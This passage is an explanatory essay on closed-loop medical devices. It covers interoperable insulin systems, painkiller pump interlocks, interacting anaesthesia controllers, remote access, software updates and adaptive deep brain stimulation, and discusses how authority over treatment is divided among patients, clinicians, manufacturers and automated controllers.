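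The FDA has created three categories that let companies submit the parts of an insulin system separately. It set out the requirements in *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022).

| Category | First device | Main duties of its maker |
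|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Dexcom G6, 2018 | Show that readings are accurate and that gaps in the data won't stop connected devices from working |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | Tandem t:slim X2, 2019 | Show that the pump delivers accurately, detects blockages and stays safe if it loses its controller |
| Interoperable automated glycaemic controller | Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 | Show that dosing works in patients, and specify which sensors and pumps are good enough |

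The controller's maker does most of the coordination. It must have a strategy for ensuring that connected devices meet its specifications, and must list the compatible ones in its labelling. It also needs to agree on a plan with the other makers for who reports injuries, handles complaints and investigates faults. Otherwise, each company could refer a user with unexplained low blood sugar to another.

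Devices described as "interoperable" may still work only with certain sensors or pumps. According to ADCES, Abbott's Libre 3 Plus sensor works with Tandem's t:slim X2 pump but not with Tandem's Mobi pump. The FDA has a separate product code for integrated sensors that aren't intended for automated insulin dosing.

#### When every part meets its standard

Even if each company does its job, their products can together give a bad dose. For adults, the FDA requires strong evidence that more than 87% of sensor readings are within 20% of a laboratory blood measurement. Suppose a person's blood glucose is 184 mg/dL and the sensor reads 220, almost 20% too high. With the target of 110 and correction factor of 50 from the earlier example, and no active insulin, the controller gives 2.2 units instead of about 1.5. Glucose falls to 74 instead of 110.

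The sensor was within the 20% limit and the controller followed its formula, so the maker of the controller has to design for the errors that the sensor standard allows. The FDA notes in its guidance on closed-loop devices that a sensor accurate enough for a person who double-checks surprising readings may not be accurate enough to guide a pump automatically.

The sensor standard is stricter about the most dangerous errors. When a sensor reads above 180 mg/dL in the clinical study, the matching blood value must never be below 70, because a controller could respond by giving more insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. The standard also limits how often a sensor may show glucose rising when it is falling fast, because some controllers use the trend to forecast glucose.

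#### When two commands reach one pump

The FDA's pump rule lists conflicting commands as a risk. Suppose a controller on a phone calculates a 1-unit correction just as the user gives 3 units from the pump. If the controller's command reaches the pump before the controller has a record of the manual dose, the user gets 4 units. The FDA requires the pump and controller to share information about their current state, and it expects makers to test failsafe features, but it lets them decide which command takes priority.

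The pump and the controller must both keep records of commands, confirmations, alarms and lost connections. If someone has severe low blood sugar overnight, investigators can use these records to check whether the controller ordered too much insulin or the pump delivered more than the controller ordered. The records help only if the companies share them, which is one reason the controller's maker needs an agreement with the other companies.

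### A painkiller pump that can refuse its patient

Hospitals have a related problem with patient-controlled analgesia, in which a patient presses a button for a dose of painkiller, usually an opioid given into a vein. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* dates the method to 1971 and explains that it lets patients get relief without waiting for a nurse. Opioids can slow breathing dangerously, but a patient who becomes very drowsy normally stops pressing the button.

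This protection fails if a relative presses the button for a sleeping patient. It also does not stop the small continuous flow that some pumps deliver even while the patient sleeps. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) describes one such pump, an open-source reference pump that researchers designed at the FDA's request.

Patient-controlled morphine pumps have a lockout interval, the minimum time between doses. With a seven-minute lockout, a patient who presses the button constantly can receive nine 1 mg doses in the first hour. Doubling the lockout to 14 minutes reduces this to five. However, an ordinary lockout depends only on time, so the pump allows the next dose even if the patient is barely breathing.

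An interlock adds a check on the patient's condition. A clip on the finger measures blood oxygen and sends the reading to supervising software. When the patient presses the button, the pump gives a dose only if the lockout has ended and the oxygen reading is high enough. The software can block a dose but can't start one, so the patient still decides when to ask for pain relief.

The pump, the monitor and the software may come from different companies. Engineers use the term "integrated clinical environment" for a system that connects them around one patient. *On Line Service Composition in the Integrated Clinical Environment* describes its main parts: equipment with compatible interfaces, a network controller that carries messages, and a supervisor that uses those messages.

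#### What happens when the oxygen data are late

An interlock is only useful if the refusal arrives in time:

time to measure + time to send + time to decide + time to stop the pump + time for the last dose to take full effect < time until oxygen becomes dangerously low

The last dose matters because the pump can't remove morphine it has already given. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes research showing that this kind of interlock is feasible, provided the network delivers messages within tight time limits. In a 2014 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, Pajic and colleagues combined patient simulations with a mathematical check of the system's timing, and described a design that stays safe when the network fails.

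In another design, by Kim and colleagues, the supervisor sends the pump several commands in advance. Suppose it updates the pump every 10 seconds and sends "allow, allow, refuse". If the next two messages are lost, the pump follows the second command and then the third. If it still receives nothing, it goes into a fail-safe mode. A longer list would stop brief network faults from interrupting pain relief, but the pump could also give a dose based on older oxygen readings.

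#### A small test in patients

Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, tested a pump with an interlock in 19 women after gynaecological surgery. The lockout, or minimum time between doses, started at seven minutes and changed with the patient's demands, oxygen level and heart rate. The pump paused if her oxygen level or heart rate crossed a safety limit, or if no usable reading arrived for 15 seconds. If the patient had recovered by the end of the pause, the pump resumed with a longer lockout. Critical readings stopped the pump until a nurse or doctor had reviewed the patient and restarted it.

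Fourteen patients had at least one pause and ten had an emergency stop. Two had oxygen saturation below 90% for more than a minute, but none had a clinically significant breathing problem. All 19 said they were satisfied.

The results suggest that patients will accept a pump that sometimes refuses their requests. They don't show that the interlock prevented any harm, because the study had no comparison group and excluded people with sleep apnoea or significant lung disease, who are at particular risk. Emergency stops in more than half of a fairly healthy group seem like a lot of work for nurses. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that measurement artefacts can cause false alerts.

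An interlock that checks only oxygen and pulse has a more basic weakness. Patients often receive extra oxygen after surgery, which can keep the blood oxygen reading normal while breathing slows, so the interlock could allow another dose. Sng and colleagues plan to add a measurement of breathing rate.

A supervisor that controls several pumps needs to know which drug is in each one. Pausing a painkiller is usually safe, but *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests that a pump that maintains someone's blood pressure may need to fall back to a fixed rate instead.

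The supervisor and the pump also need to use the same units. Suppose the supervisor orders 5 micrograms a minute of a drug supplied at 16 micrograms per millilitre. The correct rate is 18.75 mL an hour, but a pump that reads the command as 5 mL an hour would deliver about a quarter of the intended dose. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automated blood pressure treatment, lists consistent units and synchronized clocks among the conditions for a safe connection.

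Some hospitals already employ people to look after these connections. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes a US health system that programs its infusion pumps, including painkiller pumps, automatically over two-way links. A dedicated nurse there monitors whether staff use the links as intended. These links copy a clinician's order to the pump and don't adjust treatment to the patient's condition, but a system that did adjust treatment would need at least as much attention.

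### When two controllers treat the same patient

During an operation, one controller may manage blood pressure while another manages the depth of anaesthesia. The FDA uses this example to explain how two controllers can interfere with each other. Anaesthetic drugs tend to lower blood pressure. Drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) can affect the brain-wave reading that the anaesthesia controller uses to estimate how deeply the patient is asleep.

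Suppose the brain-wave reading is 10 points too high, meaning that the anaesthesia is too light. In this invented example, one unit of anaesthetic lowers the reading by 5 points and blood pressure by 4 mmHg. One unit of vasopressor raises blood pressure by 8 mmHg and the reading by 1 point.

| Controller that responds | Extra dose | Effect on the other loop |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 2 units | Blood pressure falls by 8 mmHg |
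| Blood pressure | 1 unit | Brain-wave reading rises by 1 point |
| Anaesthesia | 0.2 units | Blood pressure falls by 0.8 mmHg |
| Blood pressure | 0.1 units | Brain-wave reading rises by 0.1 points |

Each round of doses is a tenth the size of the one before, so the extra doses total about 2.2 units of anaesthetic and 1.1 of vasopressor, and the interference does little harm.

If a unit of vasopressor raised the reading by 8 points instead of 1, the doses would settle at 10 units of anaesthetic and 5 of vasopressor. Both readings would return to target, but the patient would be getting five times as much extra anaesthetic as first calculated. At 12 points, each round of increases would be larger than the last, and the doses would keep rising until a controller reached its limit.

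Neither controller would detect the problem if it tracked only its own variable and drug. The anaesthetist is best placed to notice it, but needs to see both drug rates and how they have changed, ideally on the same screen. Otherwise, the anaesthetist could be wrongly reassured by two normal readings.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers study how control loops interact if people may use them together. A company can do this for its own products, but if a hospital buys two controllers from different companies, neither company may have tested that pair. Before using them together, the hospital should at least ask both companies whether anyone has tested the combination.

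Several automated controllers can work on one patient at once. In a randomized trial published in *Anesthesiology* in 2020, Joosten and colleagues used separate controllers for anaesthesia, fluids and ventilation in older surgical patients. A week after surgery, the automated group did better on a cognitive test than patients under manual control. The trial had only 90 participants, and anaesthetists supervised throughout, so it provides little evidence about rare conflicts or unsupervised controllers. *Fully automated life support*, a study in pigs, notes that many medical closed-loop systems still control only one variable.

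### Changing treatment from somewhere else

Remote access lets someone act on a device without seeing the patient. Most modern pacemakers and implanted defibrillators can send data from home to a clinic, but staff usually need a programming device near the patient to change the treatment. A wrong setting could stop necessary pacing within seconds, and there may be nobody at home who can help. A distant specialist can sometimes operate the programming device while trained staff stay with the patient. Some implanted heart monitors accept new settings over the internet, which is much less risky because they don't treat the heart.

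Remote monitoring helps only if someone acts on the data. In the IN-TIME trial, which Hindricks and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2014, 664 people with heart failure and an implanted defibrillator received either daily remote monitoring or standard care. Ten people died in the monitored group and 27 in the standard-care group. REM-HF, a larger trial that Morgan and colleagues published in the *European Heart Journal* in 2017, used weekly checks and found no reduction in deaths or unplanned hospital admissions. The trials differed in several ways, but how quickly staff saw and responded to problems may explain part of the difference in results.

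For children with diabetes, the person watching from a distance is often a parent. Each system in the ADCES comparison can share at least some data with others, but what it can share depends on its parts. A Tandem user with a Dexcom sensor can share glucose readings with a parent, while one with a Libre 3 Plus sensor can't.

Being able to see a child's glucose readings remotely doesn't give a parent authority to send an insulin dose. Suppose the child's glucose reaches 280 mg/dL after lunch at school. The parent can see the number but may not know that the school nurse gave insulin five minutes ago, or that the child is about to play football. A remote dose could then make the child's glucose dangerously low. Calling the school takes longer, but the nurse can check for recent insulin and planned exercise before anyone gives more.

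Some home-built insulin systems allow remote doses. AndroidAPS, for example, accepts text-message commands from approved phone numbers, requires a one-time code and normally enforces a gap between doses. These measures help confirm who sent the command and prevent accidental repeats, but a parent who sends a dose to a child at school still needs to know what is happening there.

### Updates and the end of support

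A manufacturer can change how thousands of devices behave with a software update, which gives it more reach than any individual user or clinician. The FDA requires makers of interoperable insulin controllers to provide a safe way to update them. An update can fix a fault without replacing the device, as Tandem did with the Mobi's vibration motor, but a bad update could reach many users before anyone noticed.

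Some updates need the patient's cooperation. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for Abbott pacemakers, about 465,000 of which were in use in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic, where the pacemaker ran in a backup mode for about three minutes during the update. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had the update. A patient who depended on the pacemaker could reasonably wait, because nobody had reported an attack.

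An update to a phone's operating system can silence an insulin alarm or break a connection, although the phone's maker has no formal role in the treatment. The FDA recommends that device makers have a process for identifying changes to third-party components and checking that the system still meets its specifications. However, device makers may learn of a change only after some users have installed it.

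A company can also end treatment by withdrawing support. Johnson & Johnson closed its insulin pump business, Animas, in 2017, and about 90,000 users eventually had to find another pump because they could no longer rely on getting cartridges. One missing part can end support for a combination of devices. Dexcom's G6, for which the FDA created the integrated sensor category, is absent from the July 2026 ADCES list of compatible sensors. Losing support for an implant can mean surgery to remove it, as it did for a participant in a brain implant trial.

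### Who can gain control of a device?

Security in these systems serves partly to stop unauthorized people from taking control. The FDA requires insulin pumps in its interoperable category to verify the devices they connect to and protect the data they exchange. These pumps must also stay safe when they receive values outside the permitted range.

Older devices may lack protections against unauthorized access. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings. Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with an update, so it offered replacements. Users who kept their pumps had no practical way to remove the risk, though the FDA knew of no confirmed injuries from such an attack.

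Checking identity isn't enough if the trusted device is itself at fault. Kim and colleagues' design for hospital pumps assumes that the supervisor is trustworthy. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* points out that this is a strong assumption. If an intruder took over the supervisor, or a software fault corrupted it, every connected pump would accept its commands as legitimate. Independent dose limits in each pump would reduce the damage. The GlucOS design for insulin delivery develops this idea further.

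Stronger security can also keep out people who need access. An emergency doctor may have to reprogram the ICD of an unconscious patient from another country, with no password and no time to call the patient's clinic. Designers can allow access without a password, but only from very close to the body and with every change recorded. The patient then depends partly on the people nearby being trustworthy, which is usually a reasonable risk in an emergency room.

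## What changes when the device acts on the brain?

A device that stimulates the brain can change what a person wants. Insulin pumps and defibrillators seldom do this, though they can take a decision away from someone. Stimulation may lift a person's mood, make them less cautious or change what they care about, and they then have to judge the treatment while under its influence. Low glucose also clouds judgement, but the effect usually passes within an hour, and afterwards the person can see that they were confused. Stimulation can continue for years, and the person may like how it makes them feel.

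In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. For Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement and is also involved in mood and decisions. In a 2006 review, Temel and colleagues found depression in about 8% of patients after surgery on this target, and mania or hypomania, a milder form, in about 4%. People normally slow down when choosing between two similarly good options, but Frank and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2007 that patients sped up when stimulation was on. The choices were part of a computer task, so the result doesn't show that stimulated patients make worse decisions about their own lives.

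These devices mostly treat symptoms, such as stiffness, tremor and seizures, and don't sustain life. Stopping stimulation suddenly can still be dangerous for some people with advanced Parkinson's disease, and seizures can be fatal. But many patients can turn stimulation off for a while, so clinicians can sometimes ask the same person the same question with it on and with it off.

### How adaptive stimulation works

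Conventional deep brain stimulation runs at a fixed strength. Parkinson's symptoms change through the day, easing when a dose of levodopa (the main drug) takes effect and returning as it wears off. A strength that suits a patient when the drug has worn off may cause involuntary movements (dyskinesia) when the drug is working. Adaptive stimulation is designed to adjust its strength as symptoms change.

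The implanted electrodes can record as well as stimulate. They pick up rhythmic electrical activity from nearby neurons, including the beta band, which cycles 13 to 30 times a second. Beta power, the strength of activity in this band, tends to be high when a person is slow and stiff and to fall with levodopa or stimulation. The controller is conventional control software with one or two thresholds. It raises the current when beta power is high and lowers it when beta power is low. Marks and colleagues compare it to a home thermostat.

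*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions as they ran on Medtronic's Percept implant in a trial.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High beta power | Current rises to its upper limit | Current rises gradually |
| Beta power between the thresholds | Doesn't apply | Current stays the same |
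| Low beta power | Current falls to its lower limit | Current falls gradually |
| Speed | A quarter of a second | About 2.5 minutes up and 5 minutes down |
| Purpose | Cut short long bursts of beta activity | Follow the effect of medication |

The clinician sets the thresholds and the current's upper and lower limits. In earlier experiments the current could fall to zero, and symptoms sometimes came back. Clinicians in the trial therefore set the lower limit at a strength that still gave acceptable relief.

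The limits leave the controller little room to vary the current. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight patients in Berlin. One had limits of 2.2 and 2.7 milliamps on the left side of the brain. The controller moved between them as intended, but tremor returned at the lower limit, especially before the next dose of medication. The clinicians raised that limit to 2.4 milliamps, which left the controller a range of only 0.3 milliamps.

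Patients have only the restricted controls described earlier, for changing the program or strength and for stopping stimulation. The Berlin patients could return to their previous program if they got worse. When the brain signal is unusable, the device can fall back to continuous stimulation. This is a better fallback than most insulin pumps have, because continuous stimulation is itself an established treatment.

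During setup, the implant records beta power for days or weeks so that clinicians can choose the controller's thresholds. Busch and colleagues advise patients not to change the stimulation strength or program during this period. Repeated adjustments make the recording harder to interpret and may lead to poorly chosen thresholds.

Patients may also not notice that the current has changed, especially if it changed slowly, because the speed of a change affects whether they feel it, for example as tingling. If they then feel worse, they have to work out whether the cause is the disease, their last pill or the controller.

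#### When movement misleads the sensor

In another Berlin patient, walking raised the beta reading, mostly through electrical interference from the movement, and the controller increased the current in response. If the extra current causes dyskinesia, the new movements can raise the reading again, and the controller keeps adding current until it reaches the upper limit. The clinicians lowered that limit, switched to the sensor on the less affected side, and made the controller wait 3.6 seconds before responding. Neither the patient nor a clinician chose the unwanted increases in current, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for any harm.

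Beta power is also a poor guide to how someone feels. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a critical review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that beta power has limited and inconsistent links with mood, thinking and sleep. A controller could therefore keep beta power where the clinician wants it while the patient becomes depressed or manic.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

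*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of ADAPT-PD, the largest test of adaptive stimulation so far. The trial enrolled 68 people in North America and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who could tolerate both adaptive modes spent 30 days in each, in random order. They knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, but not which adaptive mode was running.

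Participants kept diaries of their "on-time", the hours in which their symptoms were well controlled, and the main measure was on-time without troublesome dyskinesia. The trial was designed to show that adaptive stimulation didn't reduce this time much compared with continuous stimulation. It would succeed if the reduction stayed within a set limit for at least half of the participants. The original limit was one standard deviation, and the investigators later added a limit of two hours a day. In dual-threshold mode, 91% of participants stayed within the two-hour limit, compared with 79% in single-threshold mode.

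This is evidence that adaptive stimulation is not much worse than continuous stimulation for people who can tolerate it, but the evidence that it is better is weaker. In dual-threshold mode, participants gained an average of about 1.4 hours of good on-time a day, but the results varied widely. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, 22 people did better in that mode than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. In single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse. They add that ordinary reprogramming of a continuous stimulator seems to bring similar gains, though few studies have measured this.

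About a third of enrolled participants dropped out of the analysis because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal wasn't good enough, and only 30 tolerated both modes. The percentages therefore describe a selected group. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a conference report, also describes the comparisons with continuous stimulation as unblinded. People who know they are on the newer treatment may expect to feel better and fill in their diaries accordingly.

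The long-term results have a similar weakness, because participants who preferred continuous stimulation had left the study before the ten-month follow-up began. Almost everyone who entered the follow-up stayed on adaptive stimulation, and 66% reported steadier symptoms, but quality-of-life scores didn't change. It is also unclear whether adaptive stimulation saves battery power, which matters because replacing a battery requires surgery. In reports of the trial, stimulation energy fell by 11% to 15%, but sensing can increase power use by up to about 15%.

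About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation, although their diaries showed fewer hours of good on-time than with continuous stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that the diaries missed something, such as steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain hours or a greater sense of control. Expectation could also explain the preference. So could an effect of the stimulation on mood, in which case the treatment would have changed the patients' judgment as well as their symptoms. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The patient's preference should probably still carry the most weight, because a diary with a few categories leaves out much of what makes a day good or bad. But when a treatment can affect mood, a partner's or clinician's observations are a useful check.

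### Eight patients on adaptive stimulation

Busch and colleagues asked their eight patients about daily life more directly. A phone app sent them a short questionnaire six times a day, for about two weeks on continuous stimulation and another two on adaptive stimulation in dual-threshold mode. Average overall well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 on a nine-point scale. Movement also seemed to improve, but this could have been chance. Tremor and dyskinesia stayed about the same on average, though dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients.

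Six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. One went back before programming was complete because the extra visits seemed too much trouble for the likely benefit. The other went back because of persistent trouble walking, although this patient's own ratings of well-being and movement had improved. As in ADAPT-PD, patients' choices didn't always match their own reports.

The patients weren't blinded, the order of treatments wasn't randomized, and only about half of the questionnaires were answered, so some of the 0.8-point improvement in well-being could easily reflect hope about a new treatment. Automation may reduce adjustments later, but these patients needed more of them at first. They had nearly eight programming visits on average, and at the first follow-up the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of the 16 treated brain hemispheres.

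Researchers can blind patients to adaptive stimulation, at least on a small scale. Oehrn and colleagues did so in a 2024 randomized crossover trial that used a faster brain rhythm (gamma) as the signal. Adaptive stimulation reduced the time patients spent with their most bothersome movement symptom, but the trial had only four participants.

### Treating a seizure or warning about it

Two implants for epilepsy divide authority in opposite ways. When the recordings from NeuroPace's RNS System cross thresholds the clinician has set, the implant sends short bursts of current to the place where seizures seem to start, without waiting for anyone's approval. It can deliver up to five treatments for one event. If the abnormal activity continues after that, the implant waits until the event is over before it treats again. It also has a limit on how many events it treats in a day.

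An RNS implant may respond hundreds of times a day, mostly to activity that never becomes a noticeable seizure, so asking the user for permission each time would be impractical. Most users can temporarily stop all treatment with the magnet described earlier, but they can judge the treatment only by its results over months, not burst by burst. Marks and colleagues report that seizures fell by 82% among 255 participants in a long-running study after the device's approval. The study had no untreated comparison group, and people often get an implant when their epilepsy is at its worst, so the device may not account for the whole reduction.

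The other implant, made by NeuroVista, only gave warnings. Cook and colleagues reported its first human trial in *The Lancet Neurology* in 2013. Fifteen Australians received electrodes on the surface of the brain and carried a small receiver that showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a white light for moderate risk and a blue light for low risk. The software learned each person's warning signs from their own recordings, whereas adaptive stimulators use threshold rules.

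The person decided what to do about a red light. They could take a fast-acting drug, put off a swim or ask someone to stay with them. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation*, a 2018 article about participants in this trial, describes this as keeping the person in the decisional loop. It uses "closed-loop" loosely, since this loop closes only if the person acts.

The warnings worked well enough to switch on in ten of the fifteen participants. In those ten, the system would warn of an estimated 65% to 100% of seizures with a red light, depending on the participant. After four months the researchers found no significant change in their measures of clinical benefit.

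An advisory implant preserves the person's authority but leaves them with many decisions. Someone who sees a red light during a job interview has to choose between leaving and risking a seizure in front of strangers. If they leave, take a drug and have no seizure, they can't know whether the warning was false or the drug worked. A user may also rely on the blue light, which signals low risk, and take risks they used to avoid.

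Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six participants. According to the summary in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), some patients felt more in control with the device and others felt less. Gilbert and colleagues also describe severe distress in some cases. The implant gave all of the participants the same formal authority, so authority alone can't explain how they felt.

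#### The participant who wanted to keep her implant

One participant in the advisory trial felt so much better with the implant that she didn't want to give it up. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook described her as Patient R in *Brain Stimulation* in 2023. She had lived with severe epilepsy since childhood. The device's warnings let her take medication in time, and she felt confident enough to do things she had avoided for years. She came to see the device as part of herself.

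NeuroVista then ran out of money, and the participants were told to have their implants removed. Patient R resisted for as long as she could. She and her husband offered to buy the device and considered remortgaging their house, but the company wouldn't sell it. She was the last participant to have the implant taken out, and she grieved for it long afterwards.

The implant changed her by giving her information and letting her live differently, much as a good job or a guide dog might. It never stimulated her brain. The change doesn't make her wish count for less, since there is no reason to think that her judgement was impaired. Her case therefore doesn't raise the special difficulty of brain stimulation.

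There were still reasons to remove the implant. It could become infected, its battery would eventually fail, and nobody would have maintained its software after the company closed. A well-informed adult might reasonably accept those risks for a few more years of warnings. She had the right to refuse the removal surgery, but to keep the device working she would have needed a surgeon willing to look after her and a source of spare parts.

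The same problem may arise in adaptive stimulation trials. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers, 9 of whom raised the issue of access to care and maintenance after a trial. Insurers may refuse to pay for a new battery when the FDA hasn't approved the device for the participant's condition. Some researchers suggested giving participants a rechargeable conventional stimulator when the trial ended. That would not have helped Patient R, because no conventional version of her device existed.

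### Mobile and manic, or competent and bedridden

Leentjens and colleagues described a much harder case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. The patient was a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease and a stimulator in the subthalamic nucleus. With stimulation on, he could move well but was manic. He had grandiose ideas, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts. His doctors judged him unable to make decisions about his treatment. Drugs for mania didn't solve the problem, and the doctors couldn't find a setting that let him move well without mania.

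With stimulation off, he was mentally competent but bedridden. While he was in that state, his doctors asked him to choose between living in a nursing home without stimulation and living in a psychiatric hospital with it. He chose stimulation, and they committed him.

This was an ordinary continuous stimulator, so no controller was adjusting the current. An adaptive stimulator might in principle help by giving less current when the patient needs less. The title of a short 2017 article, *Closed-Loop Medical Devices Might Reduce Iatrogenic Loss of Autonomous Action Selection*, rightly raises the related possibility that automation could return some control to patients ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). But a controller that tracks beta power wouldn't detect mania, and the Dutch patient's doctors had already looked for a lower setting that worked.

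#### The case for asking with stimulation off

The simplest argument is that valid consent requires capacity, and this man had capacity only with stimulation off. If his doctors had asked him while he was manic, his answer would have carried little weight, even if it had been the same.

If a treatment makes people euphoric, most of them will approve of it while it is on, so their approval is weak evidence that it is good for them. An answer they give with the stimulation off doesn't depend on that euphoria. With it off, patients may also be more like they were when they agreed to the surgery, with the same attachments and views about money and risk.

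#### Objections

A man who can't get out of bed without stimulation is under heavy pressure to accept whatever lets him move, and Parkinson's disease can itself cause depression and apathy. He may understand his options and still choose out of desperation. This doesn't invalidate his choice, since people with painful illnesses often make decisions under pressure, but it weakens the claim that switching off the device reveals what he really wants.

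He is also choosing for a time when he will think differently. Once stimulation is back on, he may object to the locked ward, and he is the one who has to live there. His earlier consent is a good reason to continue for a while, but a weaker one after five years, when he may have forgotten what being bedridden was like and his family may have stopped visiting. Doctors could switch the device off from time to time and ask him again, but this would be frightening and physically hard on him, and they might have to do it against his protests.

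Some patients feel more like themselves with stimulation on. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2013 that autonomy and authenticity can conflict, because the state in which someone feels most like themselves may not be the one in which they are best able to decide. That feeling deserves weight, but it can't settle the matter alone, because people often feel like themselves during mania too.

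The most damaging objection is that the rule gives the wrong answer for other conditions. Researchers are also testing brain stimulation for severe depression. With stimulation off, a depressed patient may refuse treatment because she is convinced that she deserves to suffer, but she may be able to weigh the risks sensibly when it is on. A rule that always favoured the unstimulated state would uphold her refusal even though it resulted from her illness.

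A better rule is to ask in whichever state the person has the capacity to make this particular decision. The Dutch patient had that capacity only when unstimulated, so his doctors asked at the right time. The rule doesn't help when someone has capacity in both states and gives different answers. For example, stimulation might leave a man mildly elated, delighted with his life and spending a little too freely, but still competent. With the stimulation off, he might find the change embarrassing. Written instructions from before the surgery might help, but how much they should bind him is part of the wider problem of settling conflicts.

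### Should patients be able to reject a change before it happens?

Thirteen of the 23 researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. Some thought patients should be able to overrule the controller. One imagined a device that detects dyskinesia, notifies the patient that it is about to reduce the current, and lets the patient refuse. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that letting patients reject an upcoming change might be one way to give them adequate control.

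Whether a patient could practically veto each change depends on the controller. In single-threshold mode, the current can cross its whole range in a quarter of a second, which leaves no time to ask. Dual-threshold mode takes minutes, so the patient could be asked by phone, but a patient asked twenty times a day would probably start ignoring the question, as people do with other medical alarms. A veto makes more sense for rarer and larger changes, such as a new upper limit or a software update that alters the control rule. For moment-to-moment changes, it may be enough that patients can leave adaptive mode at any time, which one researcher said patients in these trials can already do.

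Other researchers wanted to limit patients' control, especially where the electrodes reach the brain's reward circuits, as in some treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A patient who can turn up the current there might do so for pleasure. Too much stimulation can also cause mania and risk-taking, which make it harder for the patient to see that the current should come down. One researcher therefore favoured letting patients turn the device on or off but not change its strength. Researchers were more comfortable giving control to tremor patients, whose treatment stimulates other parts of the brain.

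A controller can make the opposite mistake. One researcher described a future device for OCD that monitors for signs of hypomania. The patient has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding, the device mistakes the happiness for a symptom and turns the stimulation down, and the patient becomes depressed or obsessive again. There is no agreed setpoint for happiness, whereas the target for tremor is fairly clear.

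The wedding guest should be able to reject the change, but the manic patient probably shouldn't. Both may feel equally well and sure of themselves, and no brain signal yet distinguishes them reliably, though someone who knows the patient often can. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients could choose a close caregiver in advance to help adjust the stimulation or find medical care. This keeps the decision with the patient and someone close to them, but it would work badly for a patient who lives alone or whose relatives prefer them subdued.

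Clinicians' authority also worried some of the researchers. One wanted doctors to have a button for turning stimulation down remotely in an emergency, but also noted that this would let a doctor control the patient's brain from a distance. Another thought even authorized clinicians should need the patient's permission each time. That would protect patients in ordinary circumstances, but it would fail if a manic patient refused.

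### Wanting control and feeling in control

Ethicists have written a lot about automatic control of the brain, but patients seem less troubled by it. For *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who had joined adaptive stimulation trials, 20 of their caregivers and 10 people who had declined to join. Seven of the 10 decliners gave practical reasons, such as the distance to the clinic or the number of visits. Five didn't want to be among the first to try something new. Two mentioned visible wires, and two mentioned the loss of future MRI scans.

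Hardly anyone in any group mentioned, as an attraction or a worry, that the device would adjust itself. This doesn't show that they were happy about it, because the interviewers asked why people had joined or declined, not what they thought of automation. Practical problems, such as living four hours from the hospital, may also have kept people from considering the philosophical questions. Some participants took comfort in knowing that they could turn off the adaptive part and use standard stimulation, which may have made them worry less about the controller.

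Merner and colleagues followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months afterwards. All had continuous stimulators, which in practice they could only turn on or off. At three points, participants rated on a ten-point scale how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives.

After surgery, people felt more in control of their lives and wanted less control over the stimulator, although the researchers had expected both ratings to rise. Interviews with 39 of the participants showed the same shift.

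| What participants said they wanted | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control over the settings | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46% | 33% | 49% |
| No control beyond on and off | 54% | 59% | 77% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many people said more than one of these things in the same interview. For example, someone might want to turn the current up on a bad afternoon and also be afraid of breaking the device. People who wanted less control usually said they trusted the team or that the stimulator was already working well.

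Patients whose sense of control over their lives rose more tended to lose more of their wish to control the stimulator, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation). Neither change correlated with the improvement in their movement scores. Plausibly, most patients want control over the stimulator mainly to get their lives back, and lose interest in it once they can drive or see friends again. People whose stimulator works badly might well want more control, and six months is too short to show what happens as the disease gets worse.

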